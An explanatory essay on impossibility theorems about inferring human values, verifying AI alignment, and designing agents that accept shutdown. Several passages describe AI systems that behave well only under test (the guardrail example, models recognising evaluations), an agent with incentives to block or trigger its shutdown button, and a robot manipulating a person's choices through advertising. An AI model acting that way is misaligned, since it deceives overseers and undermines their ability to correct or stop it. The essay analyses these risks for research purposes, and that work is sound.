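A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of a person's good sense, habits and biases. A planner p applied to a reward function R produces the policy p(R). The pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π, which means that a person with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as observed.

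Suppose a café offers Dana a slice of cake every day, and she always eats it. At least three pairs of preferences and decision procedures are compatible with this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed habit: eats the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

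A robot built to help Dana should order more cake if she is a rational cake-lover and throw it away if she is an anti-rational cake-hater. If she is indifferent and acting out of habit, it has no reason to do either. Nothing in Dana's behaviour counts against the anti-rational explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

The theorem generalises the example. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. In the table, one could replace the two zeros in the last row with any numbers, and Dana would still eat the cake. Behaviour does restrict the planner slightly, because the planner must be able to produce π for some reward function. A planner that always refuses cake, for example, cannot be Dana's.

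Varying Dana's situation, for instance by charging for the cake or offering fruit as well, would reveal more about her preferences if she were known to be perfectly rational. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees optimal behaviour in enough environments can determine the reward function except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect any choice. Varying the situation doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because π already covers every situation, including what Dana does at each price and when there is fruit. Fixed habits can still explain her behaviour, with one habit for each situation.

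### How much the robot can lose

A policy's regret under a given reward function is how much less reward it is expected to earn than the best policy. In symbols, Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the expected total reward from following π, and V\*(R) is the highest expected total that any policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017: whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function.

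Let R be the reward function with the largest possible gap, M, between the values of its best and worst policies. Under R, the robot's policy is either at least M/2 below the best or at least M/2 above the worst. In the second case, changing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, and the robot's policy is then at least M/2 below it. Dana's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so the robot cannot rule out that its policy is at least M/2 below the best.

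Suppose the robot decides each day whether to serve cake, and Dana gets 1 if it does what she wants and −1 otherwise. If the robot serves cake every day and she doesn't want it, its regret is 2 a day, the largest possible. If it serves cake on alternate days, its regret averages 1 a day whether or not she wants cake, and no other schedule guarantees less.

This is a worst-case bound, so it shows that some instance is bad but not how common such instances are. A robot with reason to think cake-lovers more likely than cake-haters could do much better on average. The theorem shows only that the robot cannot get that reason from behaviour.

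The same gap makes it hard to tell whether an AI system is serving people or manipulating them. Suppose the robot shows Dana advertisements and she buys twice as much cake. In one compatible pair, she is still rational and now wants more cake. In another, her reward function hasn't changed, and the advertisements have led her to make choices that are bad by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to define overriding someone's preferences in the second way, as putting them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. But the robot would already need to know R to use that definition.

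### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Any set of data fits many hypotheses. The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 fit the rule "add two", along with infinitely many rules on which the next number isn't 10. No-free-lunch theorems show that, without assumptions about which patterns are likely, no learning method is better than another on average. The usual solution is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and it often works well. The paper's main result is that Occam's razor is not enough to infer preferences from behaviour, even though anti-rational Dana seems contrived enough for it to rule out.

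Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some programming language L that outputs a description of the object. For any policy π, they then construct three pairs that fit it but that nobody would accept as an account of a person's values.

- The habit pair, (p_π, 0). The planner outputs π whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
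- The greedy pair, (p_g, R_π). The reward function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. This person's only goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The reversed greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π). Here −p stands for the planner that changes the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. This person wants to avoid everything they do and always fails.

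All three pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Adding a short instruction to apply p to R turns the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that fits π into a program that outputs π. Another short instruction produces the habit pair from π, because that pair's planner is π with an unused input. The greedy pairs need only a little more code, to compare actions with π and search for the largest or smallest reward. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and these conversions add at most 500, each of the three pairs takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

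A second result is that if (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because the sign reversal in −p cancels the one in −R. The second pair needs only two extra minus signs in its program, so the opposite of a person's true reward function fits their behaviour about as simply as the true one does. A robot that maximised the opposite would do as much harm as it could by that person's standards.

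Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. If one counts only the complexity of the reward function, the habit pair is simplest, since its rewards are all zero. If one counts only the planner, the greedy pairs are simplest. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but one can get around this by splitting the possible situations into two groups and using the habit pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

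### What the proof covers and what remains a conjecture

These proofs depend on the language L. In a language where the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters, Occam's razor would select the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions described above add only a small number of bits. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but the assumption is easy to accept for the languages programmers actually use, in which a search for the largest reward takes a few lines. To design a language that gave the true pair a specially short program, somebody would already have to know people's values.

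With that premise, they prove that the three unacceptable pairs are close to the minimum complexity, and that every pair is about as complex as its negative. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the true pair is much more complex than the minimum (Conjecture 9), and they give three arguments for this.

The first argument is that a correct account of human error has to contain a great deal of detail, such as how strongly anchoring affects each person and why it seems to affect what they pay for chocolate more than for wine. The second is that people disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study by Joan Miller explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about a well-known puzzle in decision-making, some changed their minds about which choice was rational. Choosing a planner–reward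 pair means taking a side in such disputes, so the pair seems to contain information that is not in the behaviour. The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

None of this is conclusive. The true pair could be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because human behaviour is also extremely complex. If brains produce behaviour by something like planning towards goals, a program that does the same might be shorter than one that describes the behaviour some other way. The long search for a simple account is also weak evidence, because physicists are still searching for the fundamental laws, and few people conclude from this that those laws are more complicated than a list of everything that happens.

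Occam's razor is unreliable here whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, an observer who uses the razor will reach a wrong answer. If it is false, the true pair is about as complex as the three unacceptable pairs and its own negative, and the choice depends on a few bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour one pair over another by about a thousand to one. But the observer could not trust the result even if it were right, because a difference that small could come from an accident of the language, such as whether the command for finding the largest number is shorter than the command for finding the smallest.

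### The assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that human values are unknowable. People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, people must be relying on something other than behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as acting sensibly, that no amount of observation could supply. One such assumption, that people usually do what they like, rules out the anti-rational account of Dana but doesn't settle whether she eats cake every day for pleasure or out of habit.

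Existing methods already make such assumptions. The standard reward model in RLHF, for example, assumes that the better an answer is by a person's own standards, the more likely they are to choose it. This allows for random mistakes, but not for errors that most people make in the same direction.

An observer might also look inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards beat almost anything he could have, but he has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and the two goals assign opposite rewards in this hand. Suppose Alice is a program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to be after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is below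 one half, she is trying to lose. The theorem doesn't exclude this approach, since both programs make the same call and differ only inside. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really means that, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

Human writing may be a richer source of such assumptions, since it is full of remarks about what people want and where they went wrong. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considered whether a learning system could use it. Writing is itself behaviour, so the theorem still applies. A system might conclude that everybody is always rational and that they write only for effect. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples prevent this. Once told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, the system can treat psychology papers and novels as evidence about values.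 In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. He argues, for instance, that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste. The system would then get the labelled cases right but make large mistakes elsewhere, however intelligent it was.

Language models provide some evidence for the optimistic scenario, at least in easy cases. Asked why somebody eats cake every day, most current chatbots will suggest that the person enjoys it or has got into the habit, not that they hate cake and are perfectly irrational. The models have evidently learned much about how people explain one another's behaviour. This is compatible with the theorem, because they learned from text that already contained people's normative judgements, and developers then trained them further on human ratings. The evidence doesn't show how well they separate preferences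 from biases where people disagree, or in situations nobody has written about. A model that describes human values correctly also may not pursue them.

### When the planner is almost right

Normative assumptions can be wrong, and later results show how much that matters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked what an observer with unlimited data can learn about a person's preferences after assuming a particular planner. They considered the three planners that IRL researchers use most. In the first, the person always acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after taking it and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. The third is similar, but the person also values varied behaviour.

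If Dana is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and eating the cake is worth 2 more to her than leaving it, she eats it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. An observer can reverse the calculation and learn how strongly she prefers eating the cake from how often she refuses it. If she were perfectly rational, she would never refuse, and the observer would learn only that cake is her first choice, not how she ranks the alternatives.

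Even under Boltzmann rationality, several reward functions fit the same policy, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate proved that this is harmless as long as the system uses what it has learned in the same environment, because all the reward functions that fit then rank every possible policy in the same order. The third planner has the same property.

The guarantee fails as soon as the environment changes. Suppose Dana's favourite bakery is open on half of all days, and she doesn't think it worth the walk. One explanation is that going is worth −1 to her whether or not the bakery is open, and staying at home is worth 0. Another is that going is worth 999 if it is open and −1,001 if it is closed, which also averages −1. Both produce the same behaviour. But if the bakery starts opening on 51 per cent of days, going is worth 19 on average under the second reward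 function, so a robot that had learned it would send her out every day. Larger numbers would give the same reversal after an even smaller change. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a function and its negative. They proved that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however slight, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include some at distance 1 from each other. The same is true after a slight change in the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

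They also examined what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong. Boltzmann rationality tolerates errors in β well. If the observer assumes β = 2 when Dana's β is 1, they will think her preferences are half as strong as they are but still get the order right. The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error. None of the three planners tolerates even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes. In either case the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, the distance between two nearly unrelated reward functions. All three planners assume that people discount later rewards at a constant rate, but behavioural scientists have extensive evidence that they don't.

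These are again worst-case results. A robot would be unlikely to settle on a reward function with values like 999 and −1,001, although ruling such functions out means adding the assumption that moderate numbers are preferable. Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the reward function, but they note that the proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. They recommend using IRL cautiously, testing the reward functions it produces and combining it with other sources of data. The proofs do rule out a guarantee that one of these methods, applied to behaviour in a single environment, will find the right goals everywhere. A system can still use the reward function only where it learned it, or observe people in several environments, which Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 can reduce the ambiguity.

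### Testing an AI system instead of a person

The same difficulty arises when developers observe an AI system to find out whether it is aligned. Santos-Grueiro's *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a theorem about this from three assumptions. Evaluators see the system's behaviour only in a finite set of situations. The system may respond to cues that tend to accompany a test, such as the style of the questions. And two hypotheses about its goals imply the same behaviour in all the tested situations but different behaviour elsewhere.

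The proof shows that if both hypotheses predict the same probabilities for the system's actions in every tested situation, then every possible set of test results is equally likely under both. No rule for interpreting the results can therefore do better than guessing, and repeating the same tests won't help. In the example accompanying the theorem, an agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do, so an agent that takes risky shortcuts whenever it sees few guardrails passes every test.

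The third assumption is that a misaligned system behaves perfectly in every test, which is already most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Someone who knew enough about how training shapes a system might be able to argue that no such system would arise. But the theorem justifies rejecting any claim that a finite set of behavioural tests can, without further assumptions, certify how a system will behave everywhere. It doesn't apply to methods that also examine the system's internal workings, although certifying programs from their code has its own obstacles.

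Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If I measures how much the system can learn from its surroundings about whether it is being tested, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I). The difference is zero when the system cannot tell the two settings apart, and at most 20 percentage points when I is 0.02. Evaluators can therefore reduce the possible difference by making tests more realistic, but they could still miss an action that is very rare in both settings.

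Some current systems recognise tests. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being evaluated in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models. Claude Mythos, a later model, has shown signs of recognising tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A model that notices a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, so these findings support the second assumption but do not settle the third.

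### Which proposals the theorem refutes

Suppose somebody proposes to record everything people do and have a very powerful learning system find human values by looking for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is enough to reject this, whatever the system's design or the size of its dataset, because the theorem holds even if the system knows human behaviour perfectly. Physicists could deny the additivity premise in von Neumann's proof, but this theorem has no comparable premise. It does apply only if the goal is to separate a reward function from the planner that pursues it. Somebody who only wants to predict or imitate people can ignore it, since every pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour makes the same predictions.

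A similar proposal is to learn from what people do and from their judgements of their own mistakes. Dana eats the cake every day, but if she regularly says afterwards that she wishes she hadn't, the system could treat this as evidence that eating it was a mistake. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing the actions people take with the actions they approve of. Differences between the two may reveal biases. For example, people tend to be less patient in what they do than in what they endorse.

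The theorem doesn't refute this proposal, because the proposal adds a normative assumption that what people approve of is in some respects a better guide to their preferences than what they do. Without that assumption, Dana's regrets would just be more behaviour to explain. But nobody has shown that the proposal works. Some biases presumably affect judgements and actions alike, so comparing the two would not reveal those biases, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Martin expected that the system would still need some labelled examples of biases, though perhaps fewer.

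To apply the theorem, a reader needs to find out how the proposed system would tell a mistake from a preference. If it would use behaviour alone, the proposal fails whatever its details, and if the proposer names an assumption, someone has to examine it.

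## Proofs that no procedure can certify every AI system

No checker, meaning a program that examines another program to determine whether it will ever do harm, can be correct for every program. This limit applies even when developers have an AI system's program and can read it as well as watch what it does. The proof goes back to a result about ordinary computing that Alan Turing published in 1936, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI.

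### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Running the program answers this only if it stops, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input.

Suppose there were such an algorithm, H. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. If H's verdict is "halts", G loops forever, and if the verdict is "runs forever", G halts. When G receives its own text, H's verdict is about G itself, and G does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about G, so it cannot exist.

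A harm checker could do H's job. Suppose a checker D takes any program and always reports correctly whether it will ever delete a hospital's records. To find out whether a program P halts on some input:

1. Write a new program that first runs P on that input in a sealed simulation, where nothing P does has any effect outside.
2. Add a last line that deletes the records once the simulation has finished.
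3. Apply D to the new program, without running it.
4. If D reports that the program will delete the records, P halts. If not, P runs forever.

This would solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist either. The argument is a reduction, like the one for RSA signatures, but it needs no hardness assumption, because Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a version of this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They considered a containment procedure that would simulate a superintelligent machine and stop it before it harmed anybody. They assumed that the machine can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world, and concluded that total containment of this kind is impossible. The proof depends only on the ability to run any program. A spreadsheet with macros and unlimited memory has the same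 ability, so the theorem doesn't show that superintelligence is especially hard to contain. It also doesn't apply to a machine that has no means of doing the harm, such as one that can't reach a hospital's records because they are on paper.

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as "never gives instructions for making nerve gas". No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

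The proof resembles the one about the hospital. A program that runs forever without any output either has the property or lacks it. Suppose it has the property (the other case works the same way), and let Q be a program that lacks it. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and, if P halts, does whatever Q does. The new program has the property if P runs forever, because it never outputs anything, and lacks it if P halts, because it then behaves like Q. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide whether P halts.

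Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A short script can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains a command for deleting files.

### What a finite record can settle

These proofs show that any checker must fail on some program, either by clearing a harmful one or by not clearing a safe one. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory. Pérez-Acle proved the following about three simple rules.

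| Rule | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos you receive | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If a program opens the safe at step 500, running it for 500 steps proves the violation. But a million steps without opening the safe don't prove that the program won't open it on the next one. With the secret memos, even a violation can be impossible to confirm, because when one report is shorter than the other, the program may have stopped writing the shorter one or may only be writing it slowly.

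Pérez-Acle gives an example a few lines long. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove since 1742. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any test a gatekeeper has time for will find nothing wrong. But nobody can certify the program without proving the conjecture.

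For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, we can also write a safe program that it fails to clear. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook permits the program itself, and does something harmful if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would have cleared it wrongly. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without doing harm. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

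Programs like this are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the 24-instruction programs, running each for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent, and 128 steps missed none. The theorem is a worst-case result, and someone usually has to construct the bad case deliberately.

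*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is closely related to Turing's result, to argue that no set of chatbot guardrails can catch every prompt it is meant to block.

### Finite machines and the cost of checking them

Every real computer has finite memory, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to it. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs a deterministic program that receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat itself. A program that has done no harm by then never will, so whether it will ever do harm is decidable.

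This would, however, take far too much computation to be practical. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and 2⁸¹⁹² has 2,467 digits. A cleverer checker can avoid most of this work for many programs, but not for all. Pérez-Acle proved that if programs may run for at most T steps, any checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some short program. That program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong. In a test with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran such a program for the full time allowed judged it correctly. The proof does not rule out a fast checker that sometimes returns no verdict.

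The same distinction applies to neural networks. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so it always halts. Many such networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and it is easy to check whether it can produce a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

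Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given simple property is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to verify. They showed how to turn a logical formula into a network that produces a forbidden output exactly when its inputs make the formula true. A fast method for finding bad inputs would therefore also find how to make such formulas true, and so solve thousands of scheduling and design problems for which nobody has a fast general method. In the same paper, they verified several properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Their method succeeded because it could usually rule out many combinations of active and inactive units at once.

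Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, builds on Rice's theorem and this NP-hardness result to conclude that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable. A procedure is sound if it certifies only aligned systems, complete if it certifies every aligned system over all possible inputs, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. The result assumes that "aligned" is an exactly specified property of what the system computes, and that the procedure must work for every system in a broad class. The problem is undecidable for systems that can run any program. It is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, so the conclusion for them also depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. Agarwal places language models that take in a limited amount of text only in the NP-hard case.

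Agarwal points out that developers can have two of the properties if they give up the third. Exact solvers are sound and complete for feed-forward networks but can take exponential time. Methods that check a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. A learned score, like the reward model in RLHF, is fast and applies to every system, but misaligned systems sometimes pass.

The first version of the paper contained a further argument that fails because its requirements contradict each other. It required alignment to depend only on what a system computes, but also to differ between two systems that compute exactly the same thing. The revised version relies on two barriers instead of three: the computational barrier and the limit on what a finite set of tests can establish.

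Agarwal also illustrates the conclusion with an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that tracks the range of values each unit can take certified areas of up to 49 per cent of this region, but was inconclusive for areas of 64 per cent or more. Such methods lose precision because they treat related quantities as independent. For an x between 0 and 1, for example, the method gives the range of x − x as −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A computer could check this network exactly in a moment, because 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, on each of which the network is linear. The experiment therefore shows only a weakness of one fast method, and the evidence that large networks are hard to verify comes from the proof.

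### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gabriel Melo and colleagues argued in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that developers can avoid undecidability by building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. If the inputs also have a fixed length, developers can in principle check every case. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita objects that this works for one machine at a time, but a self-improving system might become a series of different machines. A useful guarantee would then have to cover every finite machine the system could become.

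He supports this with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the parts of a computer and their connections. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a run ending in a halt, with objects for the time steps and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the program halts. If the program never halts, the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore identify every program that runs forever. Running the programs would identify those that halt, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

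The mathematics is correct, but it does little to weaken Melo and colleagues' proposal. The theorem shows that no single algorithm can settle every statement about all finite machines. It is still possible to prove a particular statement about all of them, as mathematicians do when they prove that a sorting method works for lists of any length. A developer who certifies one design needs only a proof of that kind.

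Gumbau Mezquita proves a second theorem, about programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. It assumes that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe both before and after rewriting, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether rewriting will leave its safety status unchanged. The first assumption fits a requirement like "always answer" much better than a prohibition, which a silent program would satisfy.

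He wrongly infers that lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. A program could answer every question with "1", then rewrite itself to answer "2", then "3", and so on. It would never stop changing, yet a one-line proof would show that every version answers every question. He also argues that an AI supervisor capable of auditing a system that keeps changing would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor could require the system to supply a proof with every change, and a program that checks proofs can be far simpler than one that finds them.

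### Programs written to be checked

Software engineers can prove properties of particular programs despite Rice's theorem, which is about seventy years old. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The team designed the kernel to be verified and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment overall but accepts that the hardness results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The results limit the prospects of a general procedure for verifying systems in open-ended use.

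Engineers can also check programs by strangers, provided they are willing to turn some safe ones away. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to its core. A verifier admits each one only if it can establish that the program is safe. In another scheme, proof-carrying code, the author supplies a proof of safety with the program and the recipient's computer checks it. According to Pérez-Acle, the general condition for such a checker to succeed is that there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may omit other safe programs. An eBPF programmer whose safe program fails the check can usually rewrite it in a simpler form.

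Large language models are harder to verify this way. Developers set their billions of parameters by training, which does nothing to make a proof easy, and nobody has proved that such a model behaves well in general. This is a limitation of present methods and does not follow from Turing's theorem or Rice's.

### Which parts of "The Alignment Trap" are theorems

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible, which goes much further than the results above. The paper's five "pillars of impossibility" vary greatly in quality.

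The best of these proofs is Yao's, which shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Confirming that a given input is harmful is quick, but proving that no harmful input exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. This is a sound worst-case result, similar to what Katz and colleagues had already proved.

Yao extends the result to policies that may make a few errors, but only if the permitted error rate is smaller than the smallest possible rate above zero. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, all equally likely, that smallest rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The range of error rates the result covers shrinks as systems grow, and with 30 or more inputs it excludes 10⁻⁹, the rate Yao expects society to demand from powerful systems. Yao wrongly claims that 10⁻⁹ is within the intractable range for any sufficiently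 complex system. About three billion random tests without a failure would support an error rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, as long as the tests resemble real use.

The most striking claim is that safe policies have measure zero, which would mean that a network with randomly chosen parameters has no chance of being safe. Yao's proof sketch assumes that a tiny change in a network's parameters can always make a safe policy unsafe, but this is true only at the edge of the safe region. Suppose a network outputs wx + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1 are harmful. With w and b both at 0.1, the output never exceeds 0.2, and small changes to either number leave it far below 1, so the safe settings fill an area and don't have measure zero. The inference would fail even if the assumption were true. An arbitrarily small change can turn any irrational number into a fraction,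 yet a randomly chosen number is almost certain to be irrational.

The claim does hold under some definitions of safety. If "safe" meant that the output was exactly 0.5 for every input, only w = 0 and b = 0.5 would qualify, and a single point has no area. Yao's simulation uses a more ordinary definition, that the probability of a hazard is below 1 per cent. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met it. If safe policies in this sense had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero.

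Another theorem, by Yao, depends even more clearly on its definition of safety. A system that answers yes or no to each combination of m yes-or-no inputs can behave in 2^(2ᵐ) different ways. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is safe, so with four inputs, one behaviour in 65,536 is safe. If safety instead meant never answering "yes" to one particular combination, half of all behaviours would be safe. Rarity also doesn't show that developers will fail to find a safe system. A circuit that adds two numbers correctly is just as rare among all possible circuits, and engineers design such circuits without searching at random.

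The remaining arguments are mostly informal. Yao argues that a network can learn a rule only from a complete set of examples, which nobody can supply without already knowing the whole rule. The same reasoning would imply that networks cannot learn to recognise speech, but they can. The paper gives a verbal sketch instead of a proof for its claim that training a system to be more capable generally makes it less safe.

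Yao's concern about worst cases is reasonable. A capable system with bad goals might search for exactly the rare inputs or programs that defeat a checker, so their rarity in random samples is only limited reassurance. A gatekeeper can respond by rejecting everything it cannot certify, which excludes some safe programs but admits no harmful ones.

### A universal scanner and a single certified design

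Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy's 2023 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* sorts theorems by mechanism into deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The halting argument fits under deduction and NP-hardness under intractability. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are too specific, or depend too much on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. They concluded that the deductive theorems rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that no system can be secure.

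Suppose a company offers a scanner that reads the code of any AI system, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the system will ever do harm. One can reject this claim without asking how the scanner works, just as a physicist can reject the claim that a sealed machine does work forever. A faster computer or a more intelligent scanner would make no difference. The company could answer that real machines are finite, so Turing's theorem doesn't apply to them. It would then have to explain how the scanner avoids the large amount of computation that any always-correct checker needs for some programs.

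The theorem does not rule out an AI scanner that sometimes returns "don't know". Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect all computer viruses without error, yet companies have since sold useful antivirus software that misses some viruses and raises some false alarms. Such an AI scanner could also be useful despite its limits, but one would have to test it to find out how good it was.

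It is also still possible to prove that one restricted design has a particular property. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to choose insulin doses, and a short separate program replaces any dose above 10 units with 10 before it reaches the pump. One can prove that the pump never receives an instruction to deliver more than 10 units, whatever dose the network chooses. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, because it does not require predicting the network's behaviour. An engineer would still have to check that the limiting program's code is correct and that the network cannot bypass it.

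The proof covers only the upper limit. A patient who needs no insulin could still receive 10 units, and the right dose depends on facts the limiter doesn't have. Certifying a system's alignment this way would first require an exact specification of what its users intend in every situation, and no one has written one for a general-purpose AI system.

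## Theorems on agents that accept shutdown

Developers who cannot certify an AI system in advance would at least want to be able to switch it off. A chess program has no representation of being switched off and no way to prevent it, but a more capable system might have both the means to interfere and a reason to do so, because it can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Several researchers have therefore tried to determine by proof whether an agent can be both useful and shutdownable, meaning that it neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button.

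### Five requirements and a failed attempt to meet them

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button.

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or try to get somebody else to.
4. Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
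5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" considers agents that maximise expected utility, where utility scores how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. The utility function U_N represents the normal goal, and U_S rewards shutting down. The obvious design follows U_N until somebody presses the shutdown button and U_S after that. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on. It gains by keeping people away from the button if shutting down is worth 4 points, and by alarming them into pressing it if shutting down is worth 15. A value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change, for instance because it wins a lottery.

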